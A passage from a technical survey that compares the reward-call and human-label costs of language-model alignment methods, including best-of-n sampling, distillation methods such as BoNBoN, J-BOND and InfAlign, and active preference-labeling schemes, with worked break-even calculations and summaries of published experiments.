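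Learned value functions seem to handle new prompts that resemble their training prompts. The AlpacaEval gains came from value functions trained on prompts from another dataset, UltraFeedback, though both datasets consist of general instructions. A function trained on Reddit summaries of about 50 tokens has no basis for judging the middle of a long program. Without reward calls, the developer would not see this failure, but a small audit would reveal it. If the standard deviation of the reward is 1, scoring 100 finished responses gives their average reward to within about 0.1, which the developer can compare with the value the function predicted during generation.

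A changed reward makes every stored score obsolete. The developer can rescore the old responses and train again, which takes thousands of reward calls but no new text. If the new reward is a weighted mixture of two old ones, such as helpfulness and brevity, the same mixture of their plain value functions is correct without any new calls, because an average of sums is the sum of the averages. This doesn't hold for soft values.

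A changed base model is a milder problem, at least for agents. Hwang and colleagues trained value functions on runs by small Llama models and used them to guide GPT-4.1-mini. It scored 0.467 in WebShop, 0.645 in SciWorld and 0.790 in TextCraft, above best-of-15 each time. These value functions achieved about three quarters of the gain from one trained on GPT-4.1-mini's own runs in WebShop, and about half in the other two, although the SciWorld difference is within the error. Collecting training runs with a cheap model and serving with an expensive one can therefore make sense when every attempt with the expensive model is billed. FaRMA's target doesn't depend on the base model's behavior, so in principle it could remain valid after such a change, provided that the new model divides text into the same tokens.

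## When does it pay to spend the reward calls in training?

Value-guided searches often still use a reward call to score each finished candidate. Training the policy can eliminate reward calls during serving, but it takes many calls before the first user gets an answer.

Suppose training takes *T* reward calls and the trained model then needs *m* calls per prompt, while best-of-n on the base model needs *n*. After *Q* prompts, the totals are *T* + *mQ* and *nQ*, so training uses fewer calls once

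$$Q > \frac{T}{n - m}$$

With *T* = 200,000, *n* = 16 and *m* = 0, the break-even point is 12,500 prompts. A service with a million requests a day reaches it in 18 minutes. A company that wants to rewrite 2,000 product descriptions once never reaches it, because best-of-16 would take only 32,000 reward calls, less than a sixth of the number used in training. With all 200,000 calls, the company could run best-of-100 on every description.

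The formula assumes that both options give equally good responses, so *n* must be the number of samples at which best-of-n matches the trained model. Best-of-n has a win rate of *n*/(*n* + 1) over the base model, so a trained model with win rate *w* matches best-of-n at *n* = *w*/(1 − *w*). If training reaches a win rate of only 80%, it replaces best-of-4, and the break-even point rises from 12,500 prompts to 50,000. Treating the two as substitutes has some theoretical support. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that best-of-n and the best policy at a given KL divergence behave almost identically when responses are long.

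Ichihara and colleagues point out that a developer has to retrain the policy whenever users' preferences change, which uses more reward calls. An internal tool that answers 300 prompts a day and needs retraining every month serves 9,000 prompts between retrainings. That is below the break-even point of 12,500, so in this example training never saves reward calls. Calls used for tuning also count toward *T*, so picking the best of ten such runs would raise the break-even point to 125,000 prompts.

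### Reward calls in a policy-gradient run

Most RLHF training uses policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. They make responses more likely if they scored above some baseline and less likely if they scored below it. Every response in every batch takes one reward call, so

$$T = \text{steps} \times \text{prompts per step} \times \text{responses per prompt}$$

The last factor depends on where the baseline comes from. PPO trains a value function to predict it and can manage with one response per prompt. GRPO uses the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE is the simplest method of the family, and the version that Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, use as a rival to their own method draws two responses and compares each with the other. Their batches have 128 prompts. For an assumed run of 1,000 steps, the counts would be:

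| Method | Responses per prompt | Reward calls | Break-even against best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 128,000 | 8,000 prompts |
| REINFORCE | 2 | 256,000 | 16,000 prompts |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 16 | 2,048,000 | 128,000 prompts |

The table shows how easily *T* can change by a factor of ten. It doesn't rank the methods, because a larger group gives a less noisy estimate and may need fewer steps. Tuning the KL penalty also increases *T*, since nobody knows the right strength in advance. Sessa and colleagues ran REINFORCE at four strengths, which would take just over a million calls in total at 1,000 steps per run.

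### Why old scores lose their use

A policy-gradient run discards most of its reward scores soon after obtaining them, because the algorithm needs an average over responses from the current policy, and the old responses came from an earlier version. The old scores are still correct as long as the reward model stays the same.

In principle, the algorithm can correct for this by weighting each old response by its new probability divided by its old one, but a few responses soon carry most of the weight. If the policy has improved until it matches best-of-n, a base model response at quantile *u* has weight *nu*^(*n*−1). By a standard formula for effective sample size, *k* old responses are then worth about *k*(2*n* − 1)/*n*² new ones. For example, 512 scored responses are worth about 224 new ones when the policy matches best-of-4, 62 at best-of-16 and 16 at best-of-64.

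Old data becomes outdated faster in real training, because the policy's wording also drifts in ways unrelated to reward. If each token of a 200-token response becomes 2% more likely, the whole response becomes 52 times as likely. PPO therefore takes only a few training steps on each batch before sampling new responses, and during those steps it ignores any further push on a token whose probability has already moved too far (often 20%).

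Scores stay useful much longer when they describe a model that doesn't change. A developer who scores 100 base model responses to a prompt can use those scores at any later time to rank a new response against the base model. Several of the methods below rely on this. Others use a fixed set of pairs, which can be reused any number of times.

### Direct preference optimization: no reward calls, but whose responses?

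DPO trains on fixed pairs and makes no reward calls (*T* = 0), so if the preference labels already exist, it uses fewer reward calls than best-of-n from the first prompt. If the developer first has to buy 20,000 judgments from an AI judge, DPO breaks even with best-of-16 after 1,250 prompts. If the labels come from humans at a dollar each, the comparison has to be in money. The 20,000 labels then cost $20,000, while best-of-16 costs about four cents per prompt at the Gemini price of $0.0026 per call, so DPO would break even after about 480,000 prompts.

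Existing preference pairs may also compare responses unlike those the model would write. Gui and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on either pairs from public dialogue and summary datasets, which other models had written, or pairs made from the model's own responses. To make the latter, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Training on these pairs worked substantially better, even though the model was a fairly weak writer. The same reward model had relabelled the public pairs, so a difference between judges can't explain the result. But the improvement could have come from using the model's own responses, from the larger gap in quality between the best and worst of eight than between two arbitrary responses, or from both.

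Those better pairs take eight reward calls per prompt, so DPO on them no longer works without reward calls. It now trains a model on the results of best-of-n.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n distillation trains the policy so that a single response from it resembles the winner of *n* responses from the base model. The simplest version, known as rejection sampling, runs best-of-n on a set of training prompts and fine-tunes the model on the winners. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists the Llama 2 and Llama 3 papers as examples of its use. Rejection sampling reproduces best-of-n poorly, and Gui and colleagues saw only marginal improvement over the base model. It also ignores the losing responses, even though scoring them used reward calls.

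BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, uses the worst response as well. Its loss has two parts:

$$-\alpha \log \pi(y^{+}) + (1-\alpha)\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^{+})}{\pi(y^{-})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^{+})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^{-})} - c_n\right)^2$$

where *y⁺* is the best of the *n* responses and *y⁻* the worst. The first part is ordinary fine-tuning on winners. The second sets how much more the policy should favour the winner than the base model does. The target is *c_n* = (*n* − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*n* − 1)), which is the average value of this log-ratio under true best-of-n. For *n* = 8 it is about 18. Without the first part, the policy can meet the target by making both responses less likely, as long as the loser falls further. In practice the lost probability tended to go to very long responses.

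On dialogue, BoNBoN with *n* = 8 reached a win rate of around 85%, compared with a theoretical 88.9% for best-of-8. DPO and a close relative could reach similar win rates, but with responses nearly twice as long. The reward model that picked the training pairs also judged the test responses, so the 85% measures only how well BoNBoN imitates best-of-8.

With this method, each training prompt takes *n* calls, as does each prompt that best-of-n serves, so a perfectly distilled model breaks even once it has served as many prompts as it trained on. For the summarization data, that would be 14,764 prompts, whose responses took 118,112 calls to score. Imperfect distillation takes longer to break even. A win rate of 85% is equivalent to about best-of-5.7, which takes about 5.7 calls per prompt, so with eight responses for each of the 106,754 training dialogues, the model breaks even after roughly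 151,000 prompts.

### Turning best-of-n into a reward

A second approach doesn't need *n* responses per training prompt. Best-of-n multiplies the base model's probability of a response at quantile *u* by *nu*^(*n*−1), so

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} = (n-1)\ln u + \ln n$$

With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal RLHF policy has a log-ratio to the reference policy of *r*/β plus a constant. Sessa and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is exactly the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce with β = 1/(*n* − 1) and the reward ln *u*, where *u* is the response's reward percentile under the reference policy, written as a fraction. Raising *n* therefore weakens the KL penalty without taking extra calls. Because the reward is logarithmic, moving a response from the 5th percentile to the 10th increases the reward as much as moving one from the 50th to the 100th.

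The calls now go into estimating the quantile *u*. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) score base model responses to each prompt before training. PPO then trains the policy, estimating a new response's quantile as the share of those scored responses it beats. In their first experiment, a small language model learned to write positive film reviews from 5,000 prompts. Scoring 200 responses per prompt takes a million calls. Scoring 32 takes 160,000, and the results were still competitive at *n* = 10. The base model doesn't change, so the developer can reuse the scores in every tuning run.

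Thirty-two responses would be too few if *n* were much larger. The typical winner of best-of-100 beats 99.3% of base model responses, so usually none of 32 responses would score higher, and only one or two of 200 would. Amini and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve to 200 scores in their summarization experiment, where *n* was 100.

In both experiments, real best-of-n did best and the distilled model came closest to it. On the film reviews, Amini and colleagues pooled the trained models and identified those that no other model beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Half of these came from their method, 42% from DPO, and 4% each from PPO and BoNBoN. BoNBoN's poor result conflicts with the findings of Gui and colleagues, and may be partly due to a rival team having run the method.

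Even the method that comes closest to best-of-*n* can fall some way short of it. Amini and colleagues print the summaries that each method produced for one Reddit post. An independent reward model gave the base model's summary 3.08, PPO's 4.59, the distilled model's 6.79 and best-of-100's 9.18. The distilled model therefore achieved 61% of best-of-100's gain over the base model, and PPO achieved 25%. One post proves little about the average, but this result is a reason not to use *n* = 100 in the break-even formula just because the training target was best-of-100.

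### J-BOND: repeated best-of-2

Best-of-2 applied to a model that already imitates best-of-2 gives best-of-4, and each further round doubles *n* again. Sessa and colleagues build their practical algorithm, J-BOND, on this. It imitates best-of-2 of an anchor, a slowly moving copy of the policy that shifts 2% of the way toward the current policy at every step. For each prompt in the batch:

1. The policy writes one response and the anchor writes two. The reward model scores all three.
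2. The policy trains on the better anchor response, as in rejection sampling.
3. If the policy's own response scored below both anchor responses, it gets a reward of −ln 16. Otherwise it gets 0.

The unusual number in the third step makes this crude reward correct on average for a median response. Both anchor responses beat a median response a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(ln 16)/4, which equals ln 0.5, the value of ln *u* at the median.

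Combining steps 2 and 3 matters because training on winners alone tends to spread the policy over everything that best-of-n might return, while training on the reward alone tends to concentrate it on a few safe answers. In a summarization test with *n* = 8, an equal mixture of the two came close to best-of-n by both measures.

| Method | Reward calls per training prompt | Can the developer reuse the scores? |
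|---|---|---|
| BoNBoN | 8 | yes, the pairs stay fixed |
| Variational best-of-n | 32 to 200, plus 1 for each response the policy writes in training | yes, except for the policy's own responses |
| J-BOND | 3 each time the prompt comes up | no, the anchor keeps moving |

J-BOND gained more reward than REINFORCE at the same KL divergence on Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, but each run used three reward calls per prompt, compared with two for REINFORCE. J-BOND may still need fewer calls over a whole project, because one J-BOND run passes through a range of KL divergences as the policy moves away from the base model, and the developer can stop at any of them. A 1,000-step run would take 384,000 calls, against just over a million for the four REINFORCE runs, although J-BOND has its own settings to tune.

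### InfAlign: training for a model that will be sampled several times

Training and selection can also be combined. Lambert notes that the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products often use techniques related to best-of-n on models that have already had alignment training. By the doubling argument, a model that perfectly imitates best-of-4 needs four responses per prompt to match best-of-16 from the original model. In the break-even formula, *m* is then 4, and training that uses 200,000 calls saves that many after about 16,700 prompts.

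A model trained to give one good response isn't necessarily the best one to use when you sample four responses and keep the best. The weak responses will be discarded, so training the model to avoid them is partly wasted effort. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *InfAlign* that the developer can correct this by changing only the reward used in RLHF.

Balashankar and colleagues first replace the reward with its quantile *u* among the base model's responses, which they call calibration. If users will see a single response, *u* is the ideal reward for raising the win rate. If best-of-n follows, a response helps only when it beats the model's other *n* − 1 attempts and then the base model's best of *n*. At the start of training, when the two models are identical, their formula makes the value of a response proportional to *u*^(2*n*−1), apart from a constant. The ideal reward changes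 as the policy improves. They computed its final form numerically and found that e^(10*u*) does almost as well for best-of-4. The table rescales each reward to run from 0 to 1.

| Quantile of the response | Reward for a single response, *u* | Best-of-4, start of training, *u*⁷ | Best-of-4, in practice, e^(10*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

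A median response is worth almost nothing here. The distillation reward ln *u* instead mainly punishes bad responses, so a distilled model is a poor starting point for further selection. Balashankar and colleagues also treat the reverse case, in which an attacker repeats a harmful request until one bad response gets through. Because the worst of *n* responses matters in that case, the reward −e^(−10*u*) mainly penalizes responses with the lowest *u*.

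InfAlign trained versions of Google's PaLM 2 and used a larger model to judge the results. With best-of-4 applied to every model, its method's win rate was up to 3% higher than the best alternative's on helpful dialogue and up to 8% higher on summaries. Against the repeated attacks, the gain was up to 5%. A reward tuned for best-of-4 also beat the other methods at *n* = 2 and *n* = 32, so a developer doesn't need to know the exact *n* in advance.

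Calibration uses the most reward calls, because it scores 100 base model responses for each training prompt. If all 44,000 examples in the helpfulness data supplied a prompt, that would take 4.4 million calls before PPO started. If the trained model still used four calls per answer, compared with 16 for best-of-16 on the base model, it would take about 367,000 prompts to save that many calls. Scoring fewer responses would make the quantiles less exact. With 100, the standard error is 0.05 for a median response and 0.01 for one at the 99th percentile, where e^(10*u*) is most sensitive.

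Other methods skip calibration. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) tests several, including one that draws *k* responses per prompt during training and rewards only the best. This method uses *k* reward calls each time a prompt comes up but needs no preparation.

### Training against selection at equal reward calls

None of these experiments gives training and best-of-n the same total number of reward calls. Gui and colleagues and Amini and colleagues compare one response from a trained model with the best of *n* from the base model, without counting the reward calls used in training. Balashankar and colleagues match the number of scored responses in one test, but that test compares two training methods. InfAlign beat a restricted, single-round version of GRPO when best-of-4 was applied after training, and did about as well on single responses. *CellFluxRL* (2026), which generates images of how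 cells react to a treatment, found that best-of-n improved results further after reinforcement learning. It doesn't test whether the model would have done as well without reinforcement learning if all those reward calls had gone to best-of-n with a larger *n*.

A fair experiment would have to fix the number of prompts to serve, because that decides how large an *n* the same budget buys. With 200,000 calls in total:

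| Prompts to serve | Largest affordable *n* | Win rate of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 99.5% |
| 12,500 | 16 | 94.1% |
| 40,000 | 5 | 83.3% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 66.7% |

A policy that reached 85% with the same 200,000 calls would do worse than best-of-n at 12,500 prompts and better at 40,000. The two would perform equally at about 35,000 prompts.

A developer who can't predict the traffic can serve the first prompts with best-of-8 and decide later whether to distill. Best-of-8 produces eight scored responses to each prompt, which is the data BoNBoN trains on. If the developer stores all eight responses and has permission to train on users' prompts, the reward calls needed for distillation will already have been made by the time there is enough traffic to justify it.

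## Which comparisons should a limited number of human labels go to?

Best-of-n sampling, value functions and policy training usually rely on a reward model trained on human labels. These labels cost a dollar or more each and are usually the most expensive queries in the process. A developer who can afford 20,000 of them has to decide which 20,000 pairs of responses people will compare. In the standard procedure, the base model writes two random responses to each prompt and a rater compares them, regardless of how informative the comparison is.

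### Alignment as a dueling bandit

Researchers who study this decision usually describe alignment as a contextual dueling bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value and sees results only for the options it tries, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. It is "dueling" when the result is a choice between two options, and "contextual" when the best option depends on the situation, here the prompt. Each round has four steps:

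1. A prompt arrives.
2. The learner picks two responses to it.
3. A rater chooses one of them, with the Bradley-Terry probability.
4. The learner updates its reward model, its policy or both.

The usual measure of failure is regret, the reward lost by showing something other than the best response. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, also let the learner skip step 3 when it can already predict the answer, so they total regret and labels separately.

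Step 2 requires deciding which model writes the responses and which of its responses the rater sees. Liu and colleagues treat these decisions as separate ways to save labels, which they call online interaction and active exploration, respectively. In online interaction, the current policy writes the responses and learns from the labels immediately.

Labels on the base model's responses become less useful as the policy improves. Suppose the policy has reached the level of best-of-16, so that its average response beats 94% of what the base model writes. Among 20,000 random pairs of base model responses, only about 70 have both responses above that level. A reward model trained on those pairs can separate good responses from bad ones, but its training data contain almost no comparisons between good and very good responses, which raters can provide by comparing new responses from the current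 policy.

### What makes a pair informative

Suppose 100 reward models all fit the labels collected so far. For one pair of responses, all 100 give the first response a 50% chance of winning. For another pair, half of the models give the first response a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but only the second pair is worth labeling, because whichever response wins, the result will be nine times as probable under one half of the models as under the other. Either result for the first pair would be equally probable under all 100 models, so it wouldn't help distinguish between them.

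If *p* is one model's prediction and *p̄* is the average over the models, then

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}\big[p\,(1-p)\big] + \text{Var}(p)$$

The left side measures how unpredictable the label is. The first term on the right comes from variation in raters' choices, and the second comes from differences between the models. More labels can resolve only the second. The two terms are 0.25 and 0 for the first pair, and 0.09 and 0.16 for the second. A method with only one reward model can't separate the two terms, so it may use many labels on pairs where either choice will always be equally likely.

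### One hundred reward heads

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind select pairs by the variance term. In their reward model, a large network turns a prompt and response into an embedding (a list of numbers summarising the text), and a small network called a head turns the embedding into a score. They add 100 more heads, each of which sums the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. The random networks make the heads' predictions differ where labels are scarce, but the predictions converge where labels are plentiful.

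Each batch of 64 prompts then goes through these steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. It samples every token from the five most likely ones, so that the responses differ.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs among the 16, the 100 heads give 100 predictions of the rater's choice.
3. The rater compares the pair whose predictions vary most.
4. The 64 choices update the main reward model and then, separately, the learning part of each extra head.
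5. The policy trains on the updated reward model's scores, and the next batch begins.

The rater therefore sees 64 of 7,680 possible pairs. In one prompt, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and choosing between those would be uninformative. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

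Asghari and colleagues produced these examples with the initial reward model, before it had learned from any labels. At that stage the heads are random, so their variance mostly reflects how far apart two embeddings are. The rule therefore tends to pick pairs that differ in content at first, then shifts towards unsettled questions as labels accumulate.

### The nudge that prevents collapse

Asghari and colleagues prevent the collapse common in earlier online methods by adding a small positive number ε to the training signal. For a response *y* paired with *y′*, the policy changes the log-probability of *y* in proportion to

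$$p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where *p* is the reward model's prediction. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a slowly moving average of its earlier versions. If the reward model gives *y* an 80% chance of winning, then without ε the signal is +0.3 for *y* and −0.3 for *y′*. With ε = 0.05, an invented value, the signals are +0.35 and −0.25.

The paper shows that the nudge works but doesn't explain why. A plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a bad response has to raise the probability of something else, which may be text that the policy has never generated and the reward model has never scored. When the upward and downward pushes are equal, this shift in probability can build up over thousands of updates. The nudge makes the total push positive, which keeps probability on responses that the policy generates. BoNBoN's fine-tuning on winning responses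 prevents a similar failure.

Keeping a copy of the policy from before the collapse and lowering the learning rate to delay the collapse both worked too, but less well than the nudge. Without one of these remedies, online collection can't continue long enough to save many labels.

### A measured tenfold saving and a projected thousandfold one

Asghari and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with a simulated rater built from Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared four methods, each adding to the one before.

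| Method | Who writes the responses that the rater compares? | How is the pair chosen? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | the base model | at random |
| Periodic | the policy, retrained after every 25,600 labels | at random |
| Online | the policy, updated after every 64 labels | at random |
| Information-directed | the policy, updated after every 64 labels | by the variance of 100 predictions |

The last three all did much better than offline training, and the information-directed method did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline training on 200,000, a tenfold reduction. The paper gives no such ratio for the online method with random pairs, so it is uncertain how much of the reduction comes from choosing informative pairs and how much from the rest of the method.

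Part of the online methods' advantage may not come from the labels. The offline method trains its policy on random pairs of responses, while both online methods use the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, plus the nudge. These changes require more generation and reward calls but no more human labels, and they might have improved the offline method too. The team did tune each method separately, but a comparison that changed only the pairs sent to the rater would still be better evidence about label selection.

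The thousandfold saving is an extrapolation from the fitted win-rate curves, in which the exponent *b* sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. Where the new and offline curves reach the same win rate, the saving grows with the number of labels *n* as

$$\text{saving} \propto n^{\,b_{\text{new}}/b_{\text{offline}} - 1}$$

For the saving to rise from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, the ratio of the two exponents must be about 2.2. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold, and if it were 2.6, about 5,200-fold. Small errors in fitting the curves therefore greatly change the 1,000-fold estimate.

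The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising toward 100%. A 9-billion-parameter model might level off well before that, and offline training might level off even sooner because its reward model learns only from the base model's responses. If offline training leveled off below the new method's win rate, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the ratio would be meaningless.

### SEA: choosing by a randomly drawn reward model

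SEA, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses Thompson sampling, a bandit rule from 1933. The learner draws one reward model at random from those that fit the data and acts as if it were correct. Suppose response A scores 2 under every model, while B scores 3 under half of them and 0 under the rest. A has the higher average, so a learner that always picked the response with the highest average would never try B. Thompson sampling picks B half the time, until there are enough labels to tell which models are right.

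SEA scores responses with 20 small heads on top of a frozen 0.4-billion-parameter network. The policy writes 20 candidate responses to a prompt, and SEA draws a head at random and takes its highest-scoring candidate as the first response. For live users, SEA keeps drawing heads until one scores a different candidate highest and uses that candidate as the second response, so both responses are likely to be good. For paid annotators, the second response is the candidate whose predicted result against the first varies most across the heads.

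SEA also trains the policy on pairs that nobody has judged. After the first 1,000 samples, about 30% of the policy's training pairs get their labels from a randomly drawn head of the reward model. These pairs never enter the reward model's training data, so it doesn't learn from its own predictions.

In the main experiments, each method had 50,000 queries for summarising Reddit posts, with a strong reward model as the rater. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many queries as passive online DPO to reach the same win rates. Passive online DPO also trains on the policy's latest responses but doesn't select among them, so it is a fairer baseline for testing active selection than offline training is. However, SEA's extra labels from its own heads also contribute to the saving.

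Liu and colleagues measured these contributions separately using a 1-billion-parameter model. Choosing pairs with the heads beat passive sampling, and adding the heads' labels improved results further. An earlier design trained only the reward model and returned the best of n responses from a fixed language model. It stopped improving once the reward model had settled, because good label selection couldn't make the fixed model write better responses.

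Two other methods did less well. Active preference learning (APL) selects pairs by the difference in DPO's implied rewards, which come from the policy's own probabilities. It needed far fewer queries than passive sampling at 1 billion parameters, but this advantage almost vanished at 6.9 billion. Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) adds a term to the DPO loss that encourages the policy to try uncertain responses. XPO ended slightly ahead at 1 billion parameters but fell behind at larger sizes.

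With GPT-4o-mini as the rater, the methods compared with SEA ranked in a different order. APL learned quickly but then fell behind passive sampling, while XPO finished ahead of passive sampling. SEA did best with both raters, but the change in order among the others shows that ranking such methods with a single rater is risky.

### Uncertainty that matters and uncertainty that doesn't

Liu and colleagues also tried choosing both responses purely for uncertainty. This was the worst strategy for live users, as expected, since it showed them many poor responses. For paid annotation it beat the live-user rule but lost to SEA's usual combination of one promising response and one informative rival. This result may not count against the purely uncertainty-based rule of Asghari and colleagues, because that rule uses the variance of the *predicted choice*, while the strategy Liu and colleagues tested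 used the variance of the *reward gap*.

The two measures can rank pairs in opposite orders. In an invented example with four heads, A scores 2 under all of them. B scores 3, 3, 0 and 0, and C scores −1, −5, −1 and −5.

| Pair | Reward gap under each head | Variance of the gap | Variance of the predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −1, −1, 2, 2 | 2.25 | 0.094 |
| A and C | 3, 7, 3, 7 | 4.00 | 0.0005 |
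| B and C | 4, 8, 1, 5 | 6.25 | 0.013 |

Every head predicts that C will lose, and they differ only on how bad C is, which a single choice reveals little about. Selecting the pair by disagreement over the gap would still send B and C for labeling, while selecting by disagreement over the predicted choice would send A and B, because the heads differ about which of those is better. The weaker result for pure uncertainty may therefore be partly due to how uncertainty was measured.

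### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

Ji and colleagues decide only whether to request a label for each pair as it arrives, without choosing the pairs themselves. For their theoretical result, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features of a response and that, for every prompt, the best response has a reward at least Δ higher than any worse one. Under those assumptions, their algorithm needs on the order of *d*²/Δ² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, however many prompts arrive.

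The bound comes from three facts:

1. The algorithm's error about a pair is at most about √*d* times an uncertainty score, which is high when past labels say little about the features on which the two responses differ.
2. If that error is smaller than Δ, the algorithm can't mistake a worse response for the best one. It can therefore skip the label whenever the uncertainty is below roughly Δ/√*d*.
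3. Each label lowers the uncertainty for similar pairs. With *d* features, the uncertainty can exceed a threshold Γ only about *d*/Γ² times.

Substituting Γ = Δ/√*d* into *d*/Γ² gives *d*²/Δ², so halving the smallest gap or doubling the number of features quadruples the bound. An earlier algorithm's bound also grew with the cube of the number of possible responses, which made it useless for language.

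Even the new bound is too large to help set a labeling budget. With 1,000 features and a gap of 0.1, *d*²/Δ² is 100 million. The smallest gap may be close to zero, because a language model can write many pairs of almost equally good responses. The algorithm also needs to know Δ in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, which would use more labels.

Their practical method, ADPO, is much simpler. It runs DPO on a fixed set of pairs and looks at the difference between the two responses' implied rewards. If the difference is below 1.5, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 82%, ADPO asks for the label. Otherwise it trains on the policy's own prediction. (One formula in the paper has this rule the wrong way round, but the explanation and the label counts fit the version given here.)

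ADPO matched DPO with about half the labels in an experiment that started from a 7-billion-parameter model and about 62,000 labelled pairs. The comparison used the average score on six standard benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Method | Labels used | Average of all six | TruthfulQA | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 60.68 |
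| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 62.04 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 62.01 |
| ADPO without its own predictions as labels | 43,000 | 58.50 | 41.79 | 61.84 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 61.70 |

These results are weak evidence for choosing carefully which pairs to label. Ordinary DPO loses only 0.06 points when it stops after 35,700 labels, so stopping early achieves most of the reduction in labels. When ADPO skips confident pairs instead of training on its own predicted labels for them, it does slightly worse than the early-stopped DPO and uses more labels. ADPO's gain therefore seems to come from the predicted labels, and all of it is on TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averages slightly below DPO.

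Relying more heavily on predicted labels also hurt performance. With a threshold of 1.0, ADPO used only 16,000 labels, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell to 20.4, from 27.9 before any preference training. Under this rule, raters never see the policy's confident mistakes, and training on them makes the policy more confident. The benchmarks also don't directly measure whether people prefer the responses, so it remains unproven that half the labels can give equal preference quality.

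### Swiss tournaments

Chess tournaments often use the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar scores. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) applies this idea to preference labels. Its best method, Swiss InfoGain, pairs items at random in the first round and updates their ratings after every round. In later rounds, it favours pairs with the highest *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted chance that one item beats the other. This product is highest for evenly matched items.

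That may seem odd, because close pairs give the noisiest labels. But finding out which of two items is better is a different task from measuring how far apart they are. After *n* labels on one pair, the standard error of the estimated reward gap is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

Measuring a gap of 3 as precisely as a gap near zero takes about 5.5 times as many labels, because the better item wins nearly every time, so each result adds little information. A tournament can place every item on a common scale by measuring many small gaps accurately.

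In simulations with 100 items of known value, the Swiss InfoGain tournament used up to about 2,500 comparisons. Random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to recover the true values better than the tournament did. But the tournament has to run in rounds, so its pairs can't all be prepared in advance, as random pairs can.

The simulation involves no language model, and its conditions rarely occur in preference training. Each of its 100 items appears 50 times on average across 2,500 comparisons, whereas Asghari and colleagues collect one label per prompt. Responses to different prompts aren't compared with each other, so there are no standings to use. A tournament makes more sense for ranking a few dozen models, or many candidate answers to one important prompt. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos don't propose it as a replacement for active learning of a reward model.

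The rule also uses a single estimate of *p*, so it can't distinguish a true tie from a lack of data. This does limited harm in a tournament, where repeated matches improve the ratings of both items, but a preference dataset with one label per pair has no later comparisons to correct the estimate.

### When a better reward model doesn't help the policy

An informative label can improve the reward model without improving the policy. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up blocks. The reward model is most uncertain about behaviour that could hurt people, so the selection rule selects that behaviour for the overseer to label. The label improves the reward model, but the robot still can't grasp a block.

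In one experiment, an agent had to cross a flat square to reach a goal. PEBBLE, an existing method, stored the agent's past movements and requested labels for those on which several reward models differed most. The current policy no longer made most of the movements PEBBLE chose. The agent learned faster when the labels went to random recent movements instead.

Spreading labels evenly over all stored behaviour can waste most of them. Suppose the current policy's behaviour makes up 5% of what is stored. Of 1,000 labels spread evenly, only 50 will concern what the policy does now, and the reward estimates for that behaviour will have errors about 4.5 times as large as if all 1,000 labels had gone to it.

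Hu and colleagues address this problem by choosing queries at random from the policy's most recent runs, usually the last ten. They combined this with more training on recent experience and with cutting each labelled clip into shorter ones. On six simulated walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks, the combination beat PEBBLE and a stronger method with the same number of labels. Recent-only selection still helped without the other two changes. Taking 20% or 50% of the queries from all stored runs made performance worse.

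The overseer in these tests was a program that compared true rewards without error, and the tasks were very different from language tasks. The main comparison was between *random recent* behaviour and *informative old* behaviour, so it doesn't show whether informative recent behaviour would do better still. Asghari et al. and Liu et al. test that combination for language models and find that it beats random selection from the same policy.

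Both of those methods avoid the main form of the problem because the current policy generates every candidate. Hu and colleagues note that such methods don't suffer from it. ADPO is more exposed to it because it selects from a fixed dataset that other models may have generated. A milder form could still affect online methods, because the pair with the most variance may include a response that the policy rarely generates.

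### Why simple sampling does so well

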